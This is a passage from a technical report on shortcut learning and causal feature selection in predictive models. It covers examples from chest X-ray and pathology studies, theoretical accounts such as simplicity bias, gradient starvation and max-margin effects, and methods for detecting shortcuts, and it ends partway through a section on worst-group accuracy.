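# Shortcut learning and causal feature selection in predictive models trained on correlated variables

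## Prediction, correlation and causal structure

Shortcut learning happens when a predictive model relies on a relationship that holds in its training data but fails under new conditions where the intended solution would still work. One proposed remedy is causal feature selection, in which a designer or an algorithm chooses the model's input variables based on their causal relation to the target as well as how much they reduce prediction error. Both ideas start from the fact that variables in real data correlate for many different reasons, and a model can use any of these correlations to reduce its error.

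*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a neural network trained on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it; guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital system alone scores 0.861 on the pooled data. Another network identified the hospital system from the image for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two systems. Within a single system, where knowing the hospital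 system doesn't help, the pneumonia network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The Indiana set had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the size of the drop there is uncertain (the 95% interval for the score is 0.745 to 0.885), but this doesn't affect the lower scores within each of the other two systems.

### What training optimises

The quantity a model predicts is its *target*, Y. In the example, Y is whether the X-ray shows pneumonia. The *features* are the input variables the model may use: pixels in an X-ray, or age and blood pressure in a table of patient records. Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation*. It searches for the function f that makes the average error on the pooled training examples as small as possible:

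(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and target of example i, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. With plenty of data, a flexible model and a suitable loss, the fitted model approaches P(Y | features), the distribution of the target given all of the model's inputs.

No term in that formula refers to causes. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that blaming a clinical model for "cheating" is unproductive, because the algorithm cannot distinguish patterns caused by disease from those caused by hospital routine and uses any that improve its predictions.

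A *domain* is a population or setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Developers usually test a model on a randomly held-out part of their data, which measures only *in-domain* accuracy. Measuring *out-of-domain* accuracy requires data from another place or time. Lasko and colleagues count the same hospital a few years later as a new site.

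### A small causal graph

A *causal graph* represents each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. Lasko and colleagues explain the idea using heart attacks, and a simplified graph like theirs is enough to define every type of variable that matters here. Arrows run from smoking to narrowed arteries, from narrowed arteries to blocked blood flow, and from blocked blood flow to heart attack, which is the target. Smoking also has an arrow to chronic cough. Heart attack has an arrow to cardiac enzymes in the blood, which have an arrow to the laboratory result in the patient's record. Heart attack and broken leg each have an arrow to hospital admission.

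The *causal parents* of the target are the variables with an arrow directly into it. In this graph, the only one is blocked blood flow. Smoking is a more distant cause that acts through *mediators*, variables on the path from a cause to its effect. Here the mediators are narrowed arteries and blocked blood flow. All three variables correlate with heart attacks because a change in any of them passes down the chain. If a model already has the state of the blood flow as an input, smoking adds no predictive information in this graph. If blood flow wasn't measured, smoking can help predict heart attacks.

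Cough, by contrast, has no effect on the heart, yet people who cough have more heart attacks because smoking causes both. Smoking is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both a feature and the target. Among people with the same smoking habits, the correlation between cough and heart attack disappears. In this report, Z denotes a confounder recorded in the data and U denotes a hidden one. The hospital system has much the same role in the X-ray example as smoking has here. Each system leaves its own marks on the film and has its own rate of pneumonia. That rate can be higher because the hospital sees a sicker mix of patients, even if it doesn't give anyone pneumonia.

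A *downstream variable* is one that the target causes, directly or through other variables. A heart attack raises cardiac enzyme levels, so both the levels and the laboratory result that reports them are downstream of it. Downstream variables can be excellent predictors, often better than any of the target's causes, because the target produced them.

Hospital admission is also downstream, but it is a *collider*, a common effect of two variables (here, a broken leg and a heart attack). In the general population, the two are uncorrelated. Inpatients without a broken leg, however, must have been admitted for some other reason, so they are more likely to have had a heart attack. A model trained only on inpatients would therefore learn that broken legs predict healthy hearts, although neither affects the other and they share no cause. Medical records are prone to correlations of this kind. As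 Lasko and colleagues describe, what gets into a record depends on which patients seek care and which tests a clinician orders and when, and each of those decisions can depend on the causes of the disease, its effects and the site.

The word *proxy* describes what a variable carries information about, so a proxy can also belong to one of the other types. The laboratory result is a proxy for the enzymes, and cough is a proxy for smoking. In a real case from cancer pathology, several groups have built models that infer from a microscope image whether a tumour carries a mutation in the gene BRAF. Dawood, Branson and colleagues, in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, found strong dependencies between such biomarkers in the training datasets, which lead the models to learn a mixture of signals. BRAF mutations often occur together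 with microsatellite instability (MSI), another molecular feature of the tumour, so a model can use signs of MSI as a proxy for the mutation. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples across four cancers, according to the University of Warwick's March 2026 announcement, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested the models within one subgroup, such as MSI-positive tumours only. For certain tasks the models scored just over 80%, against about 75% for the tumour grade that pathologists already assign.

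Apart from chance, a feature can correlate with the target because it causes the target, because the target causes it, because the two share a cause, or because the data contain only cases selected on a common effect. P(Y | features) combines correlations from all four sources, so even a perfect estimate of it does not identify the source of a given correlation.

### Seeing and doing

Causal questions concern P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of the target when someone sets X to x, whatever value X would otherwise have had. This is a different quantity from P(Y | X = x), the distribution of the target among observed cases where X equals x. On the graph, setting X removes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

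Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of people smoke, that 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a chronic cough, and that over some period 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have a heart attack. Smokers make up 72% of the people who cough and 16% of those who do not. The risk of a heart attack is therefore 7.8% for people with a cough and 3.3% for people without one, so cough is a useful predictor. If everyone took a medicine that stopped coughing and did nothing else, it would remove the arrow from smoking to cough but leave the risk of a heart attack at the population average of 4.4%. P(heart attack | do(no cough)) is therefore 4.4%, while P(heart attack | no cough) is 3.3%.

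When Z covers every common cause of X and Y, and Y does not itself affect X, the two quantities differ only in their weights:

P(Y | X = x) = the sum over z of P(Y | x, z) × P(z | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = the sum over z of P(Y | x, z) × P(z)

The probability of an outcome among people observed to have X = x is an average over the values z of the confounder, weighted by their frequency among those people, P(z | x). To get the probability of the outcome if X were set to x, the weights are instead the frequencies in the whole population, P(z). If X has no confounders, P(z | x) equals P(z) and the two probabilities are equal. A variable downstream of the outcome can predict it without having any effect on it. A high enzyme reading, for example, is strong evidence of a heart attack, but altering the reading would neither cause nor prevent one.

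### Three aims

Whether a correlation is welcome depends on what the model is for.

If the aim is to predict in the same population the model was trained on, P(Y | features) is the right quantity to estimate, and the model can use any correlation that is stable in that population. Human experts also use such correlations. Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, as well as what is on it, and they see no reason to withhold the same information from a model. On this view, the X-ray network worked correctly at Mount Sinai and NIH by the standard of its training objective, though a clinician on a single ward would get little from a score that depends partly on which hospital the X-ray came from.

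Prediction in a changed population also requires the relationship between the features and the target to hold in the new domain. Doctors who build statistical models have long known about this problem. Lasko and colleagues trace it to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. According to them, developers still find that adding a new site's data to the training set restores performance at that site, but the model can then do little better than chance at a third.

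Zech and colleagues tested whether a correlation between hospital and pneumonia could produce such a failure. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying each system's share of the cases. When the two systems had equal rates, the model performed about as well in Indiana as on the pooled data. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one system as in the other, the model scored higher on the pooled data but did not improve in Indiana. This is better evidence for a shortcut than the original comparison between hospitals, because the cohorts were designed to differ only in where the sick patients came from. In the original comparison, equipment, patients and labelling methods all differed.

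The remaining aim is to predict the result of an action, which requires P(Y | do(X)) or a similar quantity. The standard warning is a 1997 model of pneumonia deaths. The hospital data behind it implied that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, and *Ten quick tips for deep learning in biology* retells this as a caution against reading causes into accurate predictions. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The model's developers wanted to know which patients they could safely send home, but they had data only on patients who received the usual inpatient care. They stated that they assumed low-risk patients would face a similar risk at home. For asthma the assumption is badly wrong, because sending those patients home would take away the care that protected them.

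Researchers who examined the case in 2015 changed the model's weight for asthma by hand. Lasko and colleagues think this missed the point because the model had correctly predicted risk under usual care, while its users were asking about an intervention. Their explanation is persuasive, and it fits other variables too. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* reports an analysis of 1989 pneumonia records in which the risk of death jumps at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. Untreated risk ought to rise smoothly, so doctors probably changed the treatment at those levels, and the curve combines the danger of the illness with the effect of the care.

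A single feature can serve one of these aims and not another. The enzyme test predicts heart attacks well in the hospital that supplied the data, and probably in the next one too, because the underlying biology is the same in both, but it is useless as a guide to prevention. Being a cause and being reliable across domains are separate properties, and much of the disagreement over causal features is about how often they occur together.

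### The term "shortcut learning"

The term "shortcut learning" in its current sense comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on test data from the training distribution but fail on data from a different one, which exposes a mismatch between the intended solution and the learned one. In their toy example, a small network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. All three rules would do equally well on a random held-back sample of the same pictures. When the researchers moved the objects around, the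 network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location.

Under this definition, whether a solution is a shortcut depends on somebody's intention and on which changes of conditions the tester tries, not on causation. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Later definitions add other conditions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, requires that the visual cue the robot follows be causally irrelevant to the desired action. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that matches the intended one everywhere in the training domain and is shorter to write down. These differences affect whether the enzyme test counts as a shortcut. It does not cause heart attacks, but under the 2020 definition it is a shortcut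 only if it fails somewhere that the intended solution would have worked.

The same problem has gone by many names. Geirhos and colleagues list learning under covariate shift, anti-causal learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's posture. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prefer "spurious correlations" in their survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, and list shortcut learning, group robustness and simplicity bias as other terms in use. These are not exact synonyms. They describe group robustness as a goal, consistent accuracy across subgroups, and simplicity bias as a tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first, which is one reason models learn shortcuts. Statisticians usually call a correlation "spurious" when it arises by coincidence or from a confounder, while machine learning researchers more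 often use the word for a correlation that tends to change when the data distribution shifts, whatever its cause.

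## Why training settles on shortcuts

Training minimises an error that depends only on a model's predictions, so if two features always agree in the training data, the error is the same whichever one the model uses. Suppose a cause X, a shortcut S and the target Y are equal in every training example. A linear model's prediction, w₁X + w₂S, is then equal to (w₁ + w₂)X, so its training error is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. This is true of the weights (1, 0), which use only the cause, (0, 1), which use only the shortcut, and (5, −4), which use both.

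Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the models, because their predictions differ only when X and S differ. If X and S become independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y still equals X, the average squared error is 2w₂². The error is 0 for the causal model, 0.5 for a model that weights X and S equally, and 2 for a model that uses only S. A model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1.

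Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, prove a general version of this for models that produce sound to go with video. In their setting, an event such as a cup hitting the floor causes the sound, while the appearance of the objects only accompanies the event. If appearance identifies the event perfectly in training, a model that infers the event from appearance has the same training error as one that uses the event itself. Once appearance varies independently of the event, the shortcut model's extra squared error is the average squared difference between the sound of the true event and the sound of a randomly picked event. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, similarly argue that neither next-word training nor a reward for correct answers separates causal from associational reasoning in language models when both give the same answer.

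### What breaks the tie

Factors other than error determine which solution training reaches. One is regularisation, an extra term in the training objective that favours some solutions over others. The most common kind, the ridge penalty, adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the error to keep the weights small. Of all the pairs of weights that add up to 1, (½, ½) has the smallest sum of squares, so a weak ridge penalty makes the shortcut contribute half of the prediction.

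A difference in scale can make the division far more uneven. Suppose someone records S in smaller units, so that its values are ten times those of X. Zero error now requires w₁ + 10w₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. The shortcut then contributes 100/101 of the prediction, or about 99%, because of a choice of units that has no causal meaning.

The same thing happens without any penalty. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts each weight in small steps proportional to how quickly changing that weight would reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, the weight on S moves ten times as far as the weight on X at every step, and each unit of it changes the prediction ten times as much, so training again ends with 99% of the prediction coming from S.

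In an image or a video, the network has to compute both features from pixels, so how easily each can be extracted matters, much as scale does. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the event signal in simulated video while keeping the appearance signal fixed and perfectly correlated with the event. Breaking the correlation raised the error 263-fold when the event signal was weakest but only 2.7-fold when it was strongest, so a perfect correlation can lead to a shortcut but does not have to. Increasing the number of parameters 400-fold left the error after the break at about the same level (0.173 for the smallest network and 0.184 for the largest).

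### Simplicity bias

When a shortcut is perfectly correlated with the intended feature, both predict the target equally well, which explains why a network can learn the shortcut. But networks also use shortcuts that predict the target less well than the intended feature, and most of the explanations published between 2018 and 2023 try to account for this.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute shortcut learning to a tendency to learn simple features at the expense of complex ones. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of a point on the feature's axis and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate along the axis in five bands, or "slabs",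 the boundary needs four pieces.

In one experiment, researchers stacked two pictures on top of each other. A handwritten 0 always sat above a car and a handwritten 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. When the researchers replaced the vehicle half with that of another image chosen at random, the networks' outputs hardly changed. Yet a network given only the vehicles classified 95.4% of them correctly.

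In a harsher experiment, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of several seven-slab features could predict it every time. Small networks trained without the simple feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy on test data. Adding the simple feature lowered their accuracy to about 95%, and when it was scrambled, accuracy fell to chance. An extensive search over learning rates and other training settings did not fix this. The shortcut lowered accuracy even in-domain, where shortcuts are supposed to be harmless.

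Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a dataset with one linear feature and one three-slab feature, ends up relying almost entirely on the linear one. Their definition of simplicity depends on the experimenter having built the dataset's features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition meant to apply to any data, in which a network has simplicity bias if projecting its inputs onto a few dimensions barely changes its outputs. Neither definition establishes that shortcuts in real data are usually simple, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis.

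### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a proposed explanation for why a model that has learned the feature favored by simplicity bias then learns little about the others. It depends on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is the *margin*, a number that is positive when the model classifies an example correctly and grows with the model's confidence in the correct class. An example's effect on the weight updates is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.007 when the margin is 5. Once a fast-learned feature has given most examples a large margin, those examples barely change the weights, so the model learns little from any other features they contain.

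*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way common features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to features that differ in strength. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. They then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now ignored the vertical direction and learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Longer training, several common regularisers, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

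They formally define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the fully trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap across examples, but their proof covers only very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. They also point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature holds in the new domain too, because suppressing weaker features then prevents the network from fitting noise.

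### Predictivity and availability

A network might use a feature more than its predictive value justifies because the feature is frequent, strong or simple. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) groups such reasons under *availability* and separates them from *predictivity*, the probability that the feature alone indicates the right label.

They generated data from two hidden features and controlled each property independently. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number, and less available by passing it through layers of a random network, whose scrambling a model would have to undo. They then compared the trained model with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, because that classifier may also give the shortcut some weight, and only weight beyond that counts as bias.

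When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the models relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels. This bias toward larger areas may be why backgrounds often become shortcuts.

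Availability risks being circular if the only evidence for it is that a model used the feature. The researchers first inferred it this way on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. Because the network responded to the background more than an optimal classifier would, they inferred that the background was more available than the bird. They got stronger evidence in a follow-up, where they made the birds larger, deleted patches of the background or removed its colour, and accuracy rose on images where the background pointed to the wrong label.

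### Shortcuts when the intended feature is perfect

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that in many tasks the shortcut adds no information. This contradicts a common explanation of shortcut learning, that a good predictor should use the shortcut because it adds information in the training domain. In a photograph, for example, hair colour determines whether the person is blond, whatever else is in the picture. With unlimited data, P(Y | features) would then depend on hair colour alone, and a model that estimated it correctly would work in every domain.

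Ordinary training can settle on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly, and even in a model as simple as logistic regression. In one experiment, the data had 1,000 examples and 300 columns. One column was equal to the label, +1 or −1. A second column, the shortcut, had values of +10 and −10, and its sign matched the label in 90% of examples. The other 298 columns were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than random guessing.

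When perfect classification is possible, cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Their proportions approach those of the *max-margin* solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut does as much as a weight of 1 on the perfect column, so the model can classify the 900 or so examples where the shortcut is right with only a small weight. Each of the 100 or so exceptions has its own combination of 298 random values, so many small weights on the noise columns can push the exceptions to the correct side without moving the other examples much. The model in effect memorises these exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new ones, and its accuracy on those was about 30%.

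Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution gives the shortcut more influence than the perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough and both the number of noise columns and the scale of the shortcut are large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so shortcuts don't require excess capacity, which is a popular explanation for them. They also prove that in the same setting, a linear model with an equal margin on every example must use only the perfect feature.

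This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who prove that linear networks have no availability bias. The difference is probably due to the noise. Their inputs contained only two features, so a linear model had no irrelevant columns it could use to memorise exceptions.

### Newer theory: penalties and kernels

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression with squared error. The intended feature and the shortcut each consist of many columns, and the target depends only on the intended feature. To measure reliance on the shortcut, Bombari and Mondelli replace the intended feature with one from an unrelated example and keep the shortcut unchanged. For instance, they replace a boat with a truck but keep the original background. If the model's output still correlates with the original label, the background must be responsible.

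Without a penalty, they find that this correlation is zero on average. Least squares correctly assigns the effect to the intended feature, apart from random error. A ridge penalty changes that, and the two-feature example is enough to see why. Let X and S have variance 1 and correlation r, let Y equal X, and suppose there is unlimited data. With a penalty of τ, the weight on the shortcut is

rτ / ((1 + τ)² − r²)

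If the correlation r is 0.9 and the penalty τ is 0.1, the model puts a weight of 0.73 on the cause and 0.23 on the shortcut, because spreading the weight over two correlated features makes the sum of squares smaller. Reducing τ to 0.001 cuts the shortcut's weight to 0.005. If r is exactly 1, the shortcut gets almost half the weight at either setting. A weak enough penalty therefore nearly eliminates the shortcut's weight, but only if the correlation is below 1.

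Developers seldom want a penalty of zero, since some regularisation usually improves predictions when data are limited. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and an intended feature with uncorrelated columns, the penalty with the lowest in-domain error lies in the range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rising. A developer who follows good practice and tunes the penalty on held-out data from the training domain will therefore choose a value that makes the model rely on the shortcut.

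Simplicity can also be defined without slabs. A shortcut is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a background that is blue all over. In photographs of boats and trucks, evening out the background's variation across directions made the model rely on the background less.

Neural networks use shortcuts even when trained without an explicit penalty, and Bombari and Mondelli offer a reason. They show that the predictions of a very wide network with a random, fixed first layer approach those of linear regression with a ridge penalty. This effective penalty stays above zero when the explicit one is zero, and it grows with the nonlinearity of the network's units. In their simulations with no explicit penalty, a network with a common nonlinear unit clearly relied on the shortcut, while one with an almost linear unit hardly relied on it. Hermann and colleagues had already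 found the same pattern in experiments.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, approach the problem through the order in which networks learn. NTK stands for *neural tangent kernel*, a function of two inputs:

K(x, x′) = the sum over all parameters θ of ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x′)/∂θ

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the network's output for input x. In an extremely wide network, it stays nearly constant during training. An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that the kernel only rescales, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. With squared error, the part of the error that follows a given eigenfunction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the eigenvalue and t is training time. Networks therefore learn patterns with large eigenvalues first.

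In the two-feature example, the patterns are the sum X + S, with eigenvalue 1 + r, and the difference X − S, with eigenvalue 1 − r. Training quickly learns the sum, which captures what the cause and the shortcut have in common. Telling them apart requires the difference, which training learns slowly and whose eigenvalue is zero when the correlation is 1.

Lim and colleagues apply this to data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water (a large cluster) and waterbirds on land (a small one). For a linear network, they show that patterns tied to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. They also show that learning speed doesn't fully explain why large clusters dominate, because they still dominate after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster that makes up a share π of the data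 is π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within clusters. The imbalance in these weights comes almost entirely from that variance. When it is 0.5, a cluster with 47.5% of the data has a weight of 0.49 and one with 2.5% has a weight of 0.05. When it is 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96.

The theorems cover only linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found supporting evidence in a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, shortcut labels matched the kernel's top eigenfunctions more closely than the true labels did. This gives a measure of availability that doesn't depend on the model's final behaviour, although the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

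### How strong the correlation must be

Xu and colleagues varied both the strength of the correlation and the length of training. In their simulated data, appearance matched the event in a set share of training examples and was random in the rest. The table shows the model's squared error when appearance was independent of the event. In similar runs, its in-domain error was about 0.001 regardless of the correlation's strength.

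| Training steps | 0.80 matched | 0.90 matched | 0.95 matched | 0.99 matched | 1.00 matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

At 0.95 and below, longer training moved the model towards the causal solution. It also did so at 0.99, but the model still had a substantial shortcut after 1,500 steps. At exactly 1, longer training entrenched the shortcut.

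The two-feature example behaves in much the same way. If both weights start at zero, the weight on the shortcut at time t is ½(e^(−(1−r)t) − e^(−(1+r)t)), where r is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.95, this weight peaks at 0.44 at about time 2 and takes until time 16 to fall to half its peak. At 0.99, it peaks at 0.48 and takes until about time 73 to fall by half. At a correlation of 1, it rises towards 0.5 and stays there. A developer who looks only at in-domain accuracy has little reason to keep training, because once the model has learned the sum of the two features at a correlation of 0.99, only 0.5% of the target's variance remains to be explained.

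The table doesn't give a threshold for real data. Puli and colleagues found a severe shortcut at 90% agreement that persisted through 50,000 passes through the data. The most important difference is probably that their model was trained on the same 100 or so exceptions repeatedly and could memorise them, whereas Xu and colleagues generated training batches from a simulator, so a longer run also supplied more exceptions. The useful quantity may be the number of distinct exceptions relative to the model's ability to memorise them, which a correlation coefficient doesn't measure.

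A moderate correlation across a dataset can also hide a perfect correlation within one group, leaving the model no exceptions to learn from in that group. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues matched appearance to the event for half of the event types and randomised it for the rest. The model's error after the break was 0.0488 on the matched types and 0.0012 on the others.

### Where the explanations compete

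Many of these accounts are compatible. Scale, pixel area, simplicity and large eigenvalues are partly different measurements of the same advantage, and a feature with that advantage can then reduce the gradient available for learning other features. The accounts disagree mainly about what keeps the shortcut in place at the end of training.

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to cross-entropy's tendency to maximize margins. Pezeshki and colleagues also attribute it to cross-entropy, but because examples the model already classifies well contribute less and less to training. Both propose losses that discourage very large outputs, and Puli and colleagues report that theirs reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks. Lim and colleagues reply that as the penalty on outputs becomes very strong, a linear network's solution approaches the squared-error solution, which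 has its own shortcut bias. Large margins therefore can't be the only cause, but they may still matter, since the proof covers only a linear network under an extreme penalty.

The accounts also appear to disagree about margins. Shah and colleagues argue that networks learn boundaries too close to the data, while Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to a tendency to maximise the margin. In a linear model, the smallest weights and the greatest distance from the data go together. This need not hold in a network with hidden layers, so both accounts can be right about the models they concern.

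A more basic difference is whether the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. In Puli and colleagues' data it does, so a model that relies on the shortcut has failed to find the best predictor. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, scatter makes the intended feature noisy, so even the best linear predictor gives weight to the shortcut. Similarly, omitting a cause from a regression shifts its effect onto the remaining variables that correlate with it.

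These accounts predict different results when fresh examples, including exceptions, are continually added to a dataset with a known shortcut and the correlation is held constant. If memorised exceptions sustain the shortcut, it should fade, because the model can no longer use noise to fit them all. The effective penalty that Bombari and Mondelli derive also shrinks as examples are added. If scatter in the intended feature is responsible, the shortcut should survive any amount of data and any change between cross-entropy and squared error, but disappear when the intended feature is measured more precisely. If simplicity bias is responsible, the shortcut should survive both more data and better measurement as long as the intended feature remains harder to compute. The seven-slab experiment gives some support to this last account, since its training set was large enough for the same networks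 to learn the slabs perfectly once the simple feature was removed.

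## How to find out whether a model relies on a shortcut

Accuracy on held-out data from the training domain cannot reveal a shortcut, because the held-out data contain the same correlations. Suppose a cue agrees with the target in 99% of cases. A model that uses only the cue then scores about 99% on a random held-out sample. In a test set of 1,000 cases, it makes only about 10 errors, which a developer could easily attribute to incorrect labels.

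To tell the models apart, a tester needs cases where the cue doesn't match the target, or a way to examine how each model makes its predictions.

### Testing in a new domain

Testing a model on data from another hospital can often reveal a shortcut, even if the tester doesn't suspect any particular cue. In 2018, Zech and colleagues compared the scores of pneumonia networks inside and outside their training hospitals, and in three of five comparisons the outside score was significantly lower. A network trained only at Mount Sinai, for example, scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. It scored 0.756 in Indiana, but the Indiana data included too few pneumonia X-rays to establish whether the network did worse there.

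A more extreme case soon followed in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups built networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays, taking positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources was then a perfect shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their network lost half of its predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

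A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two. Simpler models had the same drop, so excess capacity did not explain it. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently, since images in publications tend to show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. Counting only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 didn't eliminate the drop either.

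The opposite error, missing a shortcut, is harder to guard against because a shortcut can work in both domains. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either dataset. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a network can use sex as a proxy and keep its accuracy. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images similarly in both datasets. The researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the network's performance. They measured the half of its performance that was lost across domains, but inferred how much of the remaining half came from shared shortcuts.

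### Where suspects come from

A drop in performance in a new domain doesn't show which cue the model relies on, and most of the more specific tests require a candidate cue. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) look for candidates in the dataset before anyone trains a model. They score each recorded attribute for *utility*, how strongly it is associated with the target, and *detectability*, how well a model can infer it from the input.

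In a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, the attributes that scored highest on both detectability and utility were the year of the image and its original height and width. The researchers had resized all the images to the same resolution, yet the original height had a detectability of 0.887. It is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable, at 0.424, but its utility was 0.000, so a model would gain nothing by using it. To estimate how much a shortcut could lower performance, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial attribute with the same utility as the suspected shortcuts. They found that the AUC could fall by about 0.2 when the attribute was no longer associated with the label. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the model can detect the attribute perfectly.

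Another approach is to train a network to detect a single image property, such as sharpness. If that network can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, sharpness is available as a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that nobody trained a detector to find.

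Audits of this kind establish that a cue is available. They can't establish that a given model uses it.

### Accuracy on the worst-served group

If the test data record the suspected cue, the tester can divide them into groups by cue and target and calculate the accuracy in each group, the lowest of which is called the *worst-group accuracy*. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Their 10,000 training images included 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. A random held-out sample of 1,000 images with the same proportions would contain about five from the two small groups combined, too few to measure accuracy in either group reliably, so they tested on data with equal numbers of men and women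 for each hair colour.

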